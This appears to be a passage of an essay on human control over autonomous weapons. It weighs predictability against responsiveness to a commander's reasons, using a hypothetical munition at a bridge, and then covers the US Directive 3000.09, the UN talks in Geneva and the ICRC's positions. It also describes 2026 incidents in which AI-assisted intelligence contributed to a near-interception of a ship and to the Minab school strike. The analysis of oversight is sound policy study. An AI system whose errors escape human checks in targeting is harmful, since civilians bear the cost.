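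The munition responds to reasons better if we count the commander as part of the system. A commander who launches after hearing fresh reports would have held back if the reports had been different, so the commander and munition together respond to reasons until launch. After launch, they can't respond to new reasons if the link is dead. Limits on where and how long the munition can operate don't restore that ability, but they can make the period without it short enough that the reasons probably won't change.

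A radio link doesn't guarantee tracking either. An operator who approves a target every 45 seconds is involved in each decision but may have no time to respond to the reasons for or against it. By this test, a munition that could detect that its purpose had lapsed might be under better human control than a simpler one whose strikes are approved by a hurried operator.

The condition doesn't specify whose reasons count when they conflict. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later sorted reasons by how close they are to the action, using driverless cars as their example. At the bridge, the closest reason is the planner's wish to stop armoured vehicles, and the commander's wish to take the town is more distant. At three o'clock, these reasons require opposite actions. Under mission command the wider purpose takes priority, but an army would have to add that rule itself.

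### Adaptation against predictability

Before launch, the commander knows that at the south bridge the munition will either dive on an armoured vehicle inside the box before dawn, or find none and disarm itself. The commander can't predict whether diving will help to take the town. With the infantry section, the commander doesn't know whether it will fire at three, let a couple of vehicles pass first or send a runner, but expects it to do something that helps. Shattuck's experiment suggests that commanders are too confident of this.

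A weapon's actions are therefore harder to predict when it has more freedom to reinterpret its order. If it interprets orders well, the commander may still be better able to predict the result. The commander wants the town and doesn't much care how the munition helps, but other people have to plan around what it does. If it leaves the bridge because the reserves are heading for a ford, it may arrive over scouts who are hiding at the ford because headquarters told them it would stay at the bridge. The law also requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians before an attack, which they can't do for a place that the weapon might choose later.

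People who demand human control over weapons can therefore disagree about which munition to build, depending on whether they judge control by predictability or by tracking. By the tracking standard, an adaptive munition that spares the column is more under human control than the original because it responds better to the commander's reasons. Someone who thinks control means knowing in advance what a weapon will do would call it less controlled.

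Letting the weapon drop targets but never add them would reduce predictability less than meaningful human command, which lets machines choose their own actions. The commander would know every target the weapon could hit, but not which ones it would hit, and so couldn't count on it to block the bridge.

### Why armies accept it from a sergeant

Armies tolerate unpredictability from people partly because they often have no choice, since a commander can't be everywhere. When technology lets superiors watch and direct a unit from afar, they tend to reduce its freedom, as Simonetti and Tripodi reported of Afghanistan. A commander has more choice about whether to send an autonomous weapon, so necessity is a weaker excuse for tolerating its unpredictability.

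Another reason is that the commander and the section leader have learned the same doctrine and practised the same kinds of attack, which narrows the range of things the section leader is likely to do. Some of this applies to an autonomous system. Engineers can train it on doctrine, and a commander can rehearse with it for far longer than with a sergeant. What the commander learns about one copy also applies to the others until somebody changes the software. Shared training may be less reliable between people than armies assume, since long service together didn't seem to help Shattuck's officers.

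The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust, which can be betrayed, from mere reliance, such as our reliance on an alarm clock. A commander can rely on a munition with a good record, and an army could gradually give the munition more freedom, as it does with a new lieutenant. But a good record in ordinary conditions reveals little about what the munition will do in unusual ones, which are difficult to test for. With a lieutenant, the commander can also count on the lieutenant caring whether the brigade succeeds and not wanting to get anybody killed for nothing. People often misjudge how much a colleague cares about these things, but it gives them some basis for guessing what the colleague will do in a situation that neither has seen before.

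Punishment is the hardest thing to transfer from the soldier to the commander. A court martial can't deter a munition, and the munition is destroyed in its own attack. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that this leaves nobody to hold responsible, because a machine can't suffer punishment and it would be unfair to punish a commander for machine actions that the commander could neither control nor predict. Defenders of limits on place and time have a good reply for simple weapons. A commander who chose a small area and a short period could foresee what the munition would do within them, so it is fair to blame the commander. This reply becomes weaker as the munition is given more freedom.

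Punishment may also do less to make initiative safe than it seems to. An army that wants sergeants to depart from orders can't punish every honest mistake, and fear of punishment is one reason the section leader might fire on the retreating column. After a disaster, though, a court can question the section leader, who can explain what the tanks seemed to be doing and why firing made sense. A log of sensor readings may be more accurate, but it won't show why the machine fired unless the designers have found a reliable way to record its reasons.

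### The American directive

US policy relies heavily on the commander's judgement before launch. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions within one weapon. Human judgement covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control. A commander who chose the south bridge, the hours and the type of target for a good reason may therefore have exercised enough judgement before the munition took off.

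The directive also requires testing to show that a weapon can complete its attacks within a timeframe, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

How much this would help at the bridge depends on what "intentions" covers. If it means the commander's limits, the munition complies, because it strikes an armoured vehicle inside the box before dawn. If it also includes the purpose, the munition should break off at three, because it has no link for checking whether to continue. But it cannot detect that its purpose has lapsed, so it could not meet this requirement. Testers can easily check the narrow version, but the broad one would require some of the understanding that defenders of limits on place and time hoped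 to do without.

The directive favours predictability over adaptation, since a weapon must be tested again if machine learning or anything else changes how it operates. That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's request, in its Swarm Forge programme, for drones that can learn in the field. Senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver.

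The version of the directive in force in the spring of 2026 dated from January 2023. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still called for an update to the directive's definitions because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. If "armoured vehicles on the south bridge tonight" counts as a specific group, an army could argue that the munition isn't autonomous and doesn't need the extra review.

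### Geneva and the Red Cross

Drafts in the UN talks have used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the Americans' preferred word, "judgement", with the campaigners', "control". "Context-appropriate" doesn't specify how much of either is required, much as "appropriate" doesn't in the US directive. One government could read the phrase as allowing an unsupervised munition over an empty bridge at night, and another as requiring a live link everywhere.

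The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without settling this question. It gave the Group of Governmental Experts a mandate to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether the text will be binding until it is drafted, Jurist reports. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Brazil was one of seven countries that had proposed treaty negotiations, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes its ambassador as saying, "Diplomats are very slow." Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the forum works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement.

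The ICRC said it regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules, and repeated its call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and those that target people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale, allow them only where there are no civilians, and require that a person can supervise them and switch them off in time.

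The munition at the south bridge would meet several of these conditions. It attacks only military vehicles, in a small area, with no civilians nearby. But once the link fails, nobody can supervise it or switch it off. Making it adaptive enough to reinterpret its orders freely might bring it under the ban on unpredictable weapons.

The proposed ban on weapons that target people seems to need fresh support. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, posted on its law and policy blog on 3 December 2026, urges states to revisit the proposal. The blog also takes outside contributions, so the post isn't necessarily an official statement, but the post's main demand has been ICRC policy for five years.

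### A ship that almost started a war

Limits of place and time depend on the commander having the facts right at launch. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes a case in which officers had them wrong. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship. According to CNN's sources, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air.

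Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst at special operations command had written it with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

The story relies on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying or where it was going, and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

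If the account is right, the reason for the order to intercept the ship was false from the start, not overtaken by later events. Checking it therefore helped where a shorter window would not have, and officials had time to check because boarding a ship takes preparation. If they had instead sent a munition with no communications link to attack the ship, they could have discovered the mistake while the munition was on its way and been unable to stop it. A boarding party could also have inspected the cargo, although by then relations with China might already have been damaged.

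### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Other accounts put the number of children killed at about 120.

The US military had once classified the site as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that it had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. Other staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football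 pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of US press reports.

It is less clear how far AI was to blame. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that staff had relied too much on AI. Palantir's Maven suggested about a thousand targets on the first day, and some people at Central Command had expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. The Decoder reports that it is also unclear whether anyone did target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had spent months putting off a standard intelligence review of the strike. By late September, the US had not publicly accepted responsibility.

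The Minab strike is evidence against relying on the commander's judgement at launch, although it wasn't a failure of an autonomous weapon, because Tomahawks fly to a location that people have chosen. The reason for attacking the building had lapsed years before anyone gave the order, so it made little difference whether the missiles flew for ten minutes or two hours. A commander has to consider the age of the information as well as the length of the mission, and at Minab the imagery was reportedly seven years old.

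The case doesn't show that soldiers should make every such decision, since no US soldier was near enough to see the school, though anyone standing at its gate would have seen children. A missile that could recognise a playground and abort might also have spared them. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public maps and send any discrepancies to a person. But adding software can also weaken the human check. If the officials' account is accurate, some staff were relying on Maven to catch outdated information, though its maker says it was never meant to do that.

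A commander who wants to stand in for the section leader therefore needs a rule about information as well as a time limit. The brigade might forbid any launch unless somebody has observed the town within the past hour. Because the radios have been dead since two, that rule would prevent any launch after three o'clock, and the retreating column would escape. If the reserves were on their way in, the south bridge would also stay open to them.
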